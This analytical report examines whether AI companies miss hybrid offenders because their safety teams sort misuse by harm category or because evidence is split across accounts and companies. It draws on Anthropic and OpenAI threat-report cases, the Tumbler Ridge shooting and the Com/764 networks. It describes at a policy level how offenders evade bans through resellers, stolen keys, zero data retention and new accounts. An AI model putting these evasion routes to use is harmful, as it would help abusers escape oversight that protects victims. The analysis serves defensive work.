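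The disruption caused by reorganising is another reason to leave a structure alone. Corin Stone, a former senior US intelligence official, writes that reorganisations can slow an organisation down for up to several years. Managers pull experts out of their offices to create a new centre, the old offices hire replacements, and the two groups become rivals. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of None*, Stone suggests asking which gaps are easiest to manage before reorganising. By that test, a company with a tolerable structure should usually keep it and fix its worst gap.

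### A safety team reorganised by actor

A hypothetical AI company has separate teams for hacking, fraud, influence operations, child safety and violent extremism. After missing a hybrid offender, it replaces them with four teams for different types of actor: governments and their contractors, organised crime, extremist networks, and individuals acting alone. The table shows what might happen to five cases.

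| Case | Teams sorted by harm | Teams sorted by actor |
|---|---|---|
| A crime group runs romance scams and holds workers captive | Fraud sees the scams, and trafficking may have no clear owner | Organised crime has the whole case |
| A spy agency, a gang and a teenager use the same phishing kit | Fraud sees all three users | Three teams each see one user |
| A government hacker steals cryptocurrency for himself in the evenings | Hacking and fraud each see part | Governments and organised crime each have a claim |
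| Several people blackmail teenagers with sexual images | Child safety and fraud share the cases | Gangs go to one team and lone offenders to another |
| A new account asks for malware and gives no clue to its owner | Hacking takes it | No team has a clear claim |

The change helps the company deal with the crime group, as it wanted, but makes the shared phishing kit harder to spot. A fraud team might notice that three strangers had asked for nearly identical text, and train a classifier on it. After the change, each actor team knows more about its own offender but may not notice that the other two use the same tool. The teams may also reach different verdicts on the same message, a problem TSPA describes when separate products each have their own reviewers.

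Sexual blackmail of teenagers is growing, and AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder to stop* (2026) reports that scammers are using US technology for it, sometimes with fatal results. Such a case falls between two teams under either arrangement. After the reorganisation, though, both teams would need people who can recognise the signs of grooming and know when to report to NCMEC, so the company would have to hire more child-safety specialists or spread its existing ones thinly.

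New accounts are the most serious problem for sorting by actor, because they are the normal case. Investigators can often tell from a message what someone wants long before they have any evidence of who that person is. No company that bans accounts by the million can identify the person behind each one. A company that sorted everything by actor would need a team for unknown actors, and nearly all the work would go to that team. The team would soon need to divide its own cases, and the obvious way is by harm.

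Sorting by actor is therefore a poor first step, but it could work well once investigators know enough to link accounts. A company could sort incoming flags by type of harm and assign the few known groups of offenders to teams that track them across all types.

### Giving the gap an owner

The best reply to the specialisation view is that every structure has gaps, but someone should still be in charge of them. If a company knows that extortion cases tend to fall between fraud and child safety, it can make a named person responsible for them. In the *Leadership and Management* chapter of its 2005 report, a US commission on intelligence failures proposed a similar role for "mission managers", who would take charge of priority targets while the existing agencies stayed as they were.

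A specialist could object that giving cases that cross categories their own owner creates new boundaries. Somebody has to decide which cases qualify, and busy teams may hand the owner anything awkward. Stone found that intelligence agencies with overlapping and unclear roles tended to compete instead of cooperating. The owner also needs the power to act. DSIT says one mark of an effective safety team is the authority to make rapid decisions when something harmful happens. An owner who had to ask three team leaders for permission would not have that authority.

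These are reasons to define the job carefully, but they make a weak case against creating it. The arguments for specialisation apply to rules, classifiers, expert judgement and legal reports. None of them requires a reviewer to judge one flag without seeing the account's other flags. They give companies good reasons to keep their harm categories, but not to leave a known gap when they could easily make someone responsible for it.

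For example, a company could send an account to the owner whenever two teams have each dismissed a flag on it within 90 days. The owner would read the account as a whole, ask a specialist about anything technical, and either close the case or take responsibility for it. Many of these accounts would be harmless, so the company should try the rule on a sample first and count how many offenders it finds per hour of work.

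## The view that the larger gaps lie between companies and accounts

Suppose a company had a perfect misuse taxonomy, with clear rules, accurate classifiers and one team to handle every case. A scammer could still write love letters with that company's model, make the photographs with another company's and send both through a messaging app. The first company would see only the letters. On the visibility view, most misses happen because a company sees only part of the misuse, even if it sorts that part correctly.

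The missing evidence may be with another company, or on another account at the same company that nobody has linked to the first. Better categories would not help in either case. A company can look for links between its own accounts, but it needs outside help to learn what someone did elsewhere.

### A dating service staffed by software

A fraud case that Anthropic labels GTG-15001 involved several AI providers. A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per customer. Customers paid for further messages and matches with in-app coins.

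About one profile in four belonged to a real person. The studio recruited these people as gig workers for video calls and social media follows, which Claude could not provide. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the gig workers to send and rated faces for attractiveness. An image-editing model made the profile pictures.

The image provider would have seen requests for portraits, and the provider of the suggested replies would have seen small talk. Anthropic had the personas' conversations, but the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. According to Anthropic, no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio did instruct the personas never to admit that they were automated, but harmless role-play apps also require a model to stay in character, and this app was fraudulent largely because of its advertising.

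Every major AI company forbids fraud, so a better list of harms would have added little. But the case is weaker evidence that other companies held the decisive facts. The studio also used Claude to build its apps, so Anthropic had evidence about both the software and the conversations. Anthropic eventually banned many throwaway organisations, along with the accounts of the studio's employees. If the coding and the chatting took place on different accounts, which seems likely, linking those accounts might have exposed the scheme without outside help.

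### Resellers, stolen keys and missing records

Companies often treat an account as a stand-in for one person or business. The table describes three of the arrangements that make this unreliable.

| Arrangement | How it works | What the AI company may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | A middleman buys access to a model and sells it on, sometimes to people in countries the company does not serve | Who the users are, or how many share an account |
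| Stolen key | A thief uses the secret code that connects a customer's software to the model | That the requests do not come from the paying customer |
| Zero data retention | The company agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and answers | What the customer asked last month |

Some resellers are legitimate, and a business with confidential files has good reasons to want zero data retention. A classifier can still in principle score each request as it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious later has no conversations to read.

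The first biological case in Anthropic's September report involved both a reseller and zero data retention. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property. It can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. But the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further.

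They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero-data-retention service, and its developers also bought access from grey-market resellers. It later sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

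This is the best case for the visibility view. Anthropic had a rule, a working classifier and investigators who took responsibility, and the platform survived anyway. Well-defined categories were still useful, because the classifier blocked the original request and led to the investigation, though Claude later gave editorial help with the same research. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require evidence about users and their institutions, and some data retention. It is less clear whether the same is true of ordinary fraud.

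Resellers also complicate efforts to pool evidence. In another biological case, a single account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If one customer of such a relay asked for phishing text and another for malware, the account would wrongly look like a single hybrid actor. The company might be right to ban the account for reselling, but the account would not be reliable evidence of how often offenders cross categories.

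### A tip about Kenya

Sometimes another company supplies the missing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse, apparently as part of a coordinated campaign in Kenya. Anthropic searched its own records and found an account producing political posts in batches of exactly 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The same person also used this method to advertise shops.

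Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built detectors for the operation's habits. The campaign was small, and Anthropic found no sign that it had reached real people beyond its own network of fake accounts and local influencers.

The tip shows that sharing can work, but it fits the visibility view less well than it first appears to. The user had told Claude outright to make the posts look like spontaneous public comment, so Anthropic already held strong evidence of an influence operation and, as far as its account shows, had not acted on it. Anthropic seems to have lacked a detector more than it lacked evidence, and OpenAI told it where to look. Merging Anthropic's teams might not have helped, because the political posts fell under a single harm category.

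### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raises the same questions in a much graver case. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had first considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company did not find "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. On 15 February, the FBI told Canadian police that OpenAI had located two accounts,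 according to CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026).

Categories do not seem to have been the problem. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes one lawsuit alleging that the systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If so, OpenAI put the account in the right category. Signs of distress might have sat in a separate queue, and seeing them might have changed the reviewers' minds, but there is no public evidence of this.

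The threshold for telling the police is a more likely cause. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting them.

How OpenAI reached the original decision is in dispute. Thirty complaints filed in September allege that its investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that neither the head of global affairs nor public relations played a role in the decision. If the complaints are right, the investigators drew the correct conclusion from what they could see and needed neither a new taxonomy nor more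 information.

OpenAI made a separate mistake when its system for finding people who open new accounts after a ban missed her. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes a media investigation which found that her conversations touched on avoiding another ban. If that is accurate, OpenAI may have held a written clue that she had come back. This mistake supports the visibility view's claim about unlinked accounts. How much it mattered depends on what she wrote on the second account, whereas OpenAI could have made a referral in June 2025 based on the first.

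Other warning signs were out of OpenAI's reach. CTV News reported that Van Rootselaar had used the gaming platform Roblox to create a simulated massacre in a shopping mall, and that police had once seized guns from her home before returning them to their lawful owner. Police had also visited the home several times over mental health concerns, according to CFJC Today's *‘Nomadic lifestyle’ of Tumbler Ridge shooter, who created shopping mall massacre game* (2026). No AI company could have assembled all of this. The police already knew about the guns and the visits, so a referral could have added the ChatGPT account to what they had, though nobody knows what they would have done with it.

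More evidence may emerge from the courts. In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). A California judge has since ordered the records released (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). They could show whether the second account gave OpenAI another chance to act.

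They will show less about how reviewers handled the case. An investigation by British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who has asked for information about OpenAI's policies and practices, is a more promising source for that. In October, The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI was challenging the commissioner's order in court.

### How companies share signals

AI companies have a formal channel for sharing information in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. All its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and limited to threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability "unique to frontier AI". Typical subjects include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and attempts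 to corrupt training data.

The results so far reflect that scope. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* most prominently featured guidance and test datasets for cyber and biological prompts that have both good and bad uses. Two months later, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models.

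The agreement may leave out much of what hybrid actors do, because neither a dating scam nor a teenager planning a shooting is unique to frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) calls the agreement "narrowly scoped". Investigators also share information about individual cases. Anthropic told other AI companies how the dating network had used their models, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps. Anthropic does not say whether these exchanges, or the Kenyan tip, went through the Forum.

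This kind of sharing has a built-in delay because a company can warn others only about someone it has already noticed. The recipient also needs details it can match against its own records. A web address or a distinctive phrase may appear there, but the recipient can learn little about a reseller's customers from the name of the reseller's account.

Companies could share earlier and weaker suspicions, but mistakes would then do more harm. Anthropic has overturned many of its bans on appeal. If every company had copied those bans, people banned by mistake would have lost access everywhere and had to appeal to each company separately. Conversations with a chatbot can also be very private, and most people who write about violence never commit any. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information responsibly.

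If companies don't share information, a ban may only move the misuse to another model. Threat assessors told Mother Jones (2026) that urgent cases had involved chatbots other than ChatGPT, though they would not say which. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with AI companies that aren't members, but no agreement between companies can cover a model that someone runs on a private computer. When Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, the system kept running on local models.

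### Would merging the teams change anything?

If the visibility view is right, a company that merged its fraud, hacking and child-safety teams would catch few additional offenders, because the merged team would have the same fragments of evidence as before. If the divided-evidence view is right, the merged team should catch noticeably more, because one reviewer could read all the flags on an account.

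A company could test both views by searching hybrid actors' records for earlier, weaker flags and noting which account each flag was on. Flags from several categories on one account would support the divided-evidence view. Flags spread over unlinked accounts, or a lack of any relevant records, would support the visibility view. Deleted records would complicate the count, because a company that had missed a warning could appear never to have had the evidence.

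The published cases cannot replace this exercise. The dating network was mainly a fraud case, the Kenyan account an influence operation, and Tumbler Ridge a violence case. They show that offenders can escape without crossing categories, but not that unlinked accounts and evidence held elsewhere are the main reason companies miss offenders who do cross them. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is.

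Both kinds of gap can exist together, and closing one may achieve little until the company closes the other. For example, someone might run romance scams from one account and threaten his victims from another, with each account drawing one weak flag.

| | Accounts not linked | Accounts linked |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Each team dismisses one weak flag | Each team knows about both accounts but judges only its own flag |
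| Merged team | One team dismisses two apparently unrelated flags | One reviewer reads both flags together |

Only the last arrangement catches him. A company that merged its teams without linking accounts would see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that sorting by harm had never been a problem. If it linked accounts but kept the teams apart, it could wrongly conclude the same about unlinked accounts. A fairer trial would use accounts that the company has already linked, and compare the decisions of separate specialists with those of a reviewer who sees everything.

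## Networks that combine child abuse, violence and hacking

The Com is the best-documented example of offenders who cross harm categories. Police records and research suggest that child abuse, extortion and violence often occur together in these networks, but few people seem to combine child abuse with serious hacking. It is harder to establish whether harm categories have hampered the response, because most of the evidence comes from interviews and from a company that sells safety services.

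### A loose scene with several branches

"The Com" is short for "the Community". Most members are boys and young men aged 11 to 25, according to *Weaponised Loneliness*, a January 2026 briefing from Resolver, a company that investigates online harm for platforms and governments. The FBI divides the Com into Hacker Com, In Real Life Com and Extortion Com, CyberScoop reports. Resolver divides it slightly differently, into a "finance" branch that steals cryptocurrency and extorts companies, a "terror" branch that encourages violent attacks, and a "sadism" branch that coerces children into producing sexual images or harming themselves.

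764 grew out of the Com in 2021. A 15-year-old in Stephenville, Texas, founded it and named it after the first three digits of his ZIP code, according to HSToday's *Frontline Watch*. It began with the sexual blackmail of children, and some of its affiliates have since moved towards violence against strangers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributes three stabbing sprees in Europe to one affiliated group and counts four recent plots or attacks in the United States.

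Members compete for notoriety, which they call clout. Some also sell swatting (hoax emergency calls) or the publication of someone's private details, usually for cryptocurrency. A blackmailer can therefore pay someone else to frighten a victim with a hoax call. In the sadism branch, members use abuse images as currency. Resolver has stronger evidence of sales for money than of direct swaps of one crime for another, and it suspects that many of the sellers are frauds.

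Methods spread between the branches too. SIM swapping, in which a thief takes over someone's phone number, began mainly as a way to steal money. Members of the sadism branch now use it to get private material for blackmail.

However, groups can use the same methods without sharing members. Resolver calls links between the finance and sadism branches rare. In one exception, from spring 2025, it looked into a member of a ransomware group after vigilantes had published his personal details, and found a leaked conversation in which he described grooming and abusing a young girl. The abuse had nothing to do with his extortion of companies. Some hackers avoid the sadism branch for business reasons, since a company might refuse to pay a ransom to a group associated with child abuse.

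The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) similarly attributes the vast majority of British cybercrime attacks to criminals abroad who want money, and only a small number to people in Britain who are partly after notoriety. A company that treated every hacker as a possible child abuser would waste a lot of time.

### Groups that keep splitting

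Resolver describes how a series of unnamed groups grew out of an extremist chat room. The chat room's owner blackmailed a teenage girl and wrote instructions for others. A member left to start a group devoted to sexual extortion, and some of that group's members then left to form another that concentrated on violence. Police arrested leaders of the two older groups, which declined, but newcomers named their own groups in tribute to them.

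The scene has therefore lasted much longer than most of its groups. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue advises platforms to treat it as a subculture instead of a set of dangerous organisations. Some violent people on its edges, such as the Southport attacker, belong to no group.

This is a problem for a company that wants to sort its work by actor. A list of group names soon goes out of date, and a team assigned to 764 might not recognise an offshoot with a new name and the same habits. It is probably better to track those habits, along with the people who move from group to group. Even these are hard to interpret, because Resolver also finds teenagers who copy the symbols and slang to look dangerous but commit no serious crime.

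### Arrests, investigations and victims

The FBI has updated its figures several times, as ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025), The Washington Times (2026) and Citizen Portal's summary of a Dallas briefing show. BBC's *'Sadistic' online gangs of teen boys targeting children, says crime agency* gives National Crime Agency figures for Britain. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates Project Compass, a 28-country operation against the Com. Irish Examiner's *Cases of 'sadistic' online sexual exploitation of children surges globally, experts warn* gives the number of reports to NCMEC.

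| Organisation | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | May 2025 | More than 250 investigations | ABC News |
| FBI | February 2026 | More than 350 individuals under investigation, involving all 56 field offices | The Washington Times |
| FBI | May 2026 | More than 450 subjects | Citizen Portal |
| National Crime Agency | 2022 to 2024 | Sixfold rise in technology companies' reports, involving thousands of users and victims | BBC |
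| Project Compass | First year, from January 2025 | 30 arrests, 179 offenders fully or partly identified, up to 62 victims identified and four safeguarded | CyberScoop |
| NCMEC | 2025 | More than 3,000 reports of sadistic online exploitation, up 125 per cent | Irish Examiner |

The FBI switched from counting investigations to counting people, so the apparent steady rise in its numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate. A jump in reports from technology companies may mean more abuse, better detection or both. The totals may also overlap. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites more than 200 arrests in 28 countries between 2020 and 2025, and the Project Compass figure may include some of the same people.

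*Advancing Response to Sadistic Online Exploitation in Networked Youth Environments* (2026), by the American child-protection charity Thorn, warns against adding such figures together. Thorn also cites more than 2,700 victims in prosecuted cases, and thinks these networks account for a small share of child sexual exploitation but an unusually large share of the most severe harm. That gives a company a reason to pay special attention to such cases, but only a weak reason to reorganise the rest of its teams around them.

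### One suspect, several labels

Agencies describe much the same people in different terms, and the choice affects who investigates them. The table simplifies practices that vary by country.

| Label | Who uses it | What a case usually needs | Team likely to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilistic violent extremism | FBI, Public Safety Canada, Europol | Evidence of a terrorist motive or support for terrorism | Counterterrorism |
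| Sadistic online exploitation | NCMEC, National Crime Agency, Australian Federal Police | Abuse images or another defined sexual offence | Crimes against children |
| Cybercrime | Police cyber units, technology press | Evidence of hacking, data theft or online extortion | Cybercrime |

The FBI defines nihilistic violent extremists as people who are inspired by "a hatred of society at large" and want to cause its collapse. In *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, the journalist Klippenstein objects that terrorism normally means politically motivated violence and that nihilists believe in nothing. This matters in practice because, according to Thorn, investigators who pursue a case as terrorism have to show ideological motivation or material support for terrorism, which is difficult when a suspect has adopted Nazi or satanic symbols mostly to shock people.

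The label is not a criminal offence, so prosecutors have to charge other crimes. An Arizona indictment included charges of distributing CSAM, cyberstalking and conspiring to provide material support to terrorists, according to Particle.news' *FBI Expands Crackdown on '764' Child-Exploitation Network With 300+ Probes*. In April 2025, US authorities arrested two alleged leaders of 764 and charged them with operating a child exploitation enterprise. That offence requires several people acting together, so prosecutors can use child-abuse law against groups as well as individuals.

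Child-abuse charges are often easier to prove, because possessing the images is a crime whatever the motive. But Thorn says investigators who rely on these charges may not recognise or pursue the extremist side of the case. In some countries the police handle child abuse while an intelligence agency handles terrorism, and the law deliberately keeps the two apart.

Hacking charges don't depend on ideology either. But a cyber investigator with proof of a break-in may have no reason to look for a child the same person is blackmailing.

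The label given to a network does not always determine which officials handle it. Infosecurity Magazine's *‘Project Compass’ Cracks Down on ‘The Com’* calls the Com a "cybercrime gang" in its headline, but Europol's counterterrorism centre leads Project Compass. The FBI classes 764 under nihilistic violent extremism, while its Dallas office draws on its experience with crimes against children. Officials can evidently work across these categories once they know what they are dealing with.

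The labels also affect platforms. In June and July 2026, Europol (2026) and investigators from nine countries sent platforms about 4,340 links to material connected with the Com. Europol counted the links sent, not those that platforms removed. The investigators described this as action against violent extremism, although the material included child abuse, self-harm and cruelty to animals. If an authority accepts that material is terrorist content, it can also use the EU's one-hour removal orders, which do not cover other harmful material.

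The National Crime Agency has gone furthest in changing how it describes crime. Its 2026 assessment is organised around five settings, including online spaces, finance and the border, instead of a separate chapter for each threat. The agency says this reflects offenders' "agile and threat-agnostic methods". Its director general, Graeme Biggar, argues that "the same toxic online spaces" are producing cybercriminals, sex offenders and terrorists (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCA Boss Warns That Teens Are Being “Radicalized” Into Cybercrime Online*). The British government plans to merge the agency with Counter Terrorism Policing in a new National Police Service.

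Yet the assessment still rates nine threats separately, including child sexual abuse, cybercrime and fraud. Although the agency has changed how it describes the threats, it measures them in the same categories as before, much as a defender of specialisation would advise.

### What three studies found about divided teams

Thorn's study is the most direct attempt to find out whether sorting harms into categories hinders the response to these networks. Between January and March 2026, its researchers interviewed 35 people in eight countries and reviewed more than 50 public documents. Ten interviewees worked in law enforcement, ten for non-governmental organisations, seven in other frontline jobs and four in universities. Only four came from industry, and Thorn recruited people through professional networks, so the study is better evidence about police and support services than about technology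 companies.

Resolver used its own investigations and consulted dozens of outside experts. It names no platforms and disguises its cases, which protects victims but prevents readers from checking what happened. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue watched the networks and compared platforms' written rules.

All three describe a fragmented response. Thorn says that platforms typically have separate rules, detectors and procedures for child safety, fraud and extremism, and calls platforms "the first point of fracture". The police then divide cases again, often between counterterrorism and crimes against children. Managers have little reason to change this because they judge each team on its own results, so an officer who spends a month helping another unit may get no credit for it.

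The studies' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Thorn cites Resolver for its account of platforms' separate workflows and also draws on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's research. Resolver sells intelligence and detection services that span several harms, so it benefits if customers believe that narrower detectors fail. Thorn builds CSAM detection technology, according to presentation notes published by Better Internet for Kids. Their claims could still be right, but neither organisation reports how many offenders a divided team missed or tests a combined detector against separate ones.

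The reports are more convincing when they explain how evidence gets lost. Thorn describes a platform that sees a network's slang and symbols, posts about coerced self-harm, and strong hints of abuse in private channels. Together these make exploitation very likely. But if the platform can't find an illegal image, it has no established way to report the whole pattern, and the evidence may go unreported.

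Merging the platform's teams would not remove a blind spot like this, because a reviewer could recognise the pattern and still have nowhere to send it. The platform could at least act on the accounts under its own rules if those rules allowed moderators to consider several signals together, but Thorn says that many platforms' rules do not.

Sorting people into victims and offenders causes a similar problem. Resolver describes a case in which a man in his twenties groomed a teenage girl in one of these chat rooms. She later helped manipulate another person, who died. Police took her phone after a report that she had sent sexual images of herself. A child-safety reviewer might have seen her as a victim and a violence reviewer as an offender, and both would have been right. Resolver doesn't say what any platform knew beforehand, so the case can't show that separate teams caused a delay.

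Thorn found the same difficulty in support services. Some specialist interviewers may have to stop when a young victim admits to harming someone else, because continuing would create a conflict of interest. Clinicians may treat a teenager's self-harm without discovering that someone online is demanding it.

Merging teams would do little about some failures, which have simpler causes such as gaps in platforms' rules. All ten platforms that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined banned CSAM, but only six clearly covered sexual extortion. Telegram was not one of the six, although the institute's analysts consider it the most important platform for coordination among the extortion networks.

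### Where their advice differs

Resolver recommends the biggest change. It wants specialists in child safety, self-harm, graphic content, violent extremism and cybercrime to work together across teams, and it wants the law to make it easier for companies to share warnings. It also wants more support for children, many of whom it thinks could leave these networks with early help.

Thorn suggests joint task forces and a shared point of entry for cases, or at minimum liaison staff trained in more than one field. It also wants platforms to write rules that let them act on patterns of behaviour. Thorn says these rules should supplement the existing search for illegal content, because a platform that simply deletes a whole group may lose its chance of finding victims inside it.

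Thorn also warns that user reports can be misleading. Most people who see the abuse are members with strong reasons to keep quiet, and some report rivals to get them banned. A platform that relied on these reports would therefore learn much more about feuds between members than about abuse.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue disagrees with extending terrorism rules to cover these networks, because those rules tend to depend on listed groups or hatred of particular communities, and the networks often fit neither. It would rather have platforms combine their existing rules on child safety, hacking and violence in one strategy. Europol, however, treats its campaign against the same material as part of the fight against terrorism, so the experts disagree on which category should come first.

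The three studies agree more about keeping specialists, and none proposes abolishing harm categories. Thorn's liaison staff would do much the same job as the owner of cross-category cases discussed earlier.

### How platforms and joint bodies have adapted

Thorn reports that some platforms now look for the behaviour of a whole network instead of single posts, while others still don't realise that these groups use their services. Even a platform that detects these networks may leave their accounts open, because only a specialist team uses the detection or because moderators have no rule that lets them act on what it finds.

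Technology companies also work together through two joint bodies, each covering a different type of harm. The Tech Coalition, a child-safety industry group, runs Lantern, a programme for sharing signals about accounts that break companies' child-safety rules. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. An account used to blackmail children and promote attacks could be relevant to both.

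Thorn says that child-safety and counter-extremism bodies have good models for cooperation but mostly run them separately. It cites Lantern and GIFCT's database as progress, but says both depend on what companies choose to contribute. If one company shares a blackmailer's account details through Lantern and another shares the hash of his violent video through GIFCT, someone still has to discover that the two records concern the same person.

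GIFCT has begun to look beyond organised terrorism. In 2025 it ran a working group on the radicalisation of young people, which discussed communities that have no clear ideology and cause several kinds of harm. The proposal for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's report came out of that group. The report suggests using GIFCT's database and its procedure for responding to attacks as models for coordinated action against these networks.

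Copying the database would have limited use. Resolver finds that a very high proportion of the CSAM in these networks is newly made, so its hashes match nothing on file. Sharing information about accounts and behaviour would probably be more useful, but it carries the risk to innocent users described earlier.

Little public information exists on how hard regulators have pressed platforms over 764. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, said it held no record of enforcement notices or warnings to platforms in connection with 764 content. It would neither confirm nor deny whether it had assessed the network or raised it with particular companies. It may have acted informally or under broader child-safety duties.

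### Their use of AI models

None of the three 2026 studies describes members of these networks using AI models. The Australian Federal Police say criminals increasingly use AI chatbots to recruit and victimise young people, but they say this separately from their remarks on sadistic online networks. The National Crime Agency says AI has been most visible in producing abuse images and in fraud. The agency also expects criminals to build companion apps that collect secrets for blackmail. These statements are about crime in general and don't establish whether members of the Com or 764 use AI.

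Investigators get much of what they know about these networks from group chats, livestreams and the symbols members display to each other, which an AI company would rarely see. But a victim might turn to a chatbot. If a teenager told it that someone was making her hurt herself, a self-harm classifier might correctly trigger a referral to a helpline while nobody considered the person giving the orders. Companies could look for this failure by checking whether conversations flagged for self-harm also mention threats or blackmail.

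## What AI companies' threat reports show

Research on the Com and 764 contains little about AI models, so evidence about hybrid actors on AI platforms has to come from the AI companies, whose threat reports describe individual offenders in detail. The longest report, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes enough cases to count how many cross harm categories.

### Forty-two cases in seven areas

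Anthropic places each of its cases in one of seven harm areas. There are 42 cases, counting SenseTime and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies that share an entry, as one and excluding a group of fraudulent resellers described only in passing. Most cases have a number beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for an actor that abuses AI.

In this count, a case crosses areas if Anthropic says the actor did, built or planned something that belongs in a second area. The count excludes fake accounts, stolen keys and VPNs used only to get access to Claude, because including them would add fraud to a large share of the cases. Stolen data counts as surveillance only if the actor used it to watch, sort or look up people.

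The rule also excludes what an actor's customers submitted. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges to train its models. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The data reached Claude through Moonshot's accounts, but Moonshot was not watching that person.

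| Harm area | Cases | Clearly cross | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Influence operations | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Biological misuse | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distillation | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 13 | 6 |

Just under a third of the cases clearly cross types of harm, and including doubtful cases could raise the total to 19, or 45 per cent. The doubtful cases include a Turkish company that used millions of Malaysian voter records to aim propaganda at individual constituencies, which is a kind of profiling, but mostly of places. Moonshot and DeepSeek are also doubtful cases because they passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work, which arguably defrauded their customers.

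All 13 clear cases come from the first three areas in the table, where they make up slightly more than half of the cases. Eleven of them involve surveillance. This makes sense because a government that wants to silence its critics has to find them first, and may then break into their accounts or spread lies about them. Anthropic lists these as separate harms, although the people responsible carry them out as parts of one job.

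The count therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic draws up its list. If Anthropic had a single area for political repression, covering both surveillance and influence operations, five of the 13 would no longer cross areas. The list also has no area for child sexual abuse, terrorism or harassment, so someone from 764 who combined these would not be counted.

Anthropic picked these cases for being notable, so a third is not the rate among everyone who misuses Claude. Investigators also spend longer on notable cases, which makes them more likely to find a second activity. On the other hand, if nobody connected an offender's hacking with his fraud, he would appear in the reports as two ordinary cases or, more likely, not at all.

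### What the mixed cases look like

The table gives eight of the 13.

| Case | Area | Conduct that fits the area | Conduct that belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001, a Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Influence | Produced pro-Russian radio news disguised as local reporting | Tracked opposition politicians |
| GTG-54009, apparently the commercial surveillance vendor S2T | Surveillance | Sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and politics | Prepared more than 255 fake accounts |
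| GTG-14010, probably a Chinese state contractor | Surveillance | Profiled people with possible access to Uyghur fighters in Syria and tried to recruit them | Planned bot campaigns and mass complaints against Uyghur journalists |
| GTG-30004, linked to Iran | Surveillance | Profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Disguised password-stealing malware |
| GTG-30005, linked to Iran | Surveillance | Designed parts of a system for tracking number plates and phones | Compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces |
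| GTG-30006, in Iran | Surveillance | Built software to record victims' keystrokes and screens | Built phishing pages and tools to steal whole mailboxes |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Cyber | Stole companies' data and demanded payment | Sold stolen payment cards |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Cyber | Attacked hotel-booking, finance and AI companies | Used bots to open verified accounts and hijacked victims' identity checks |

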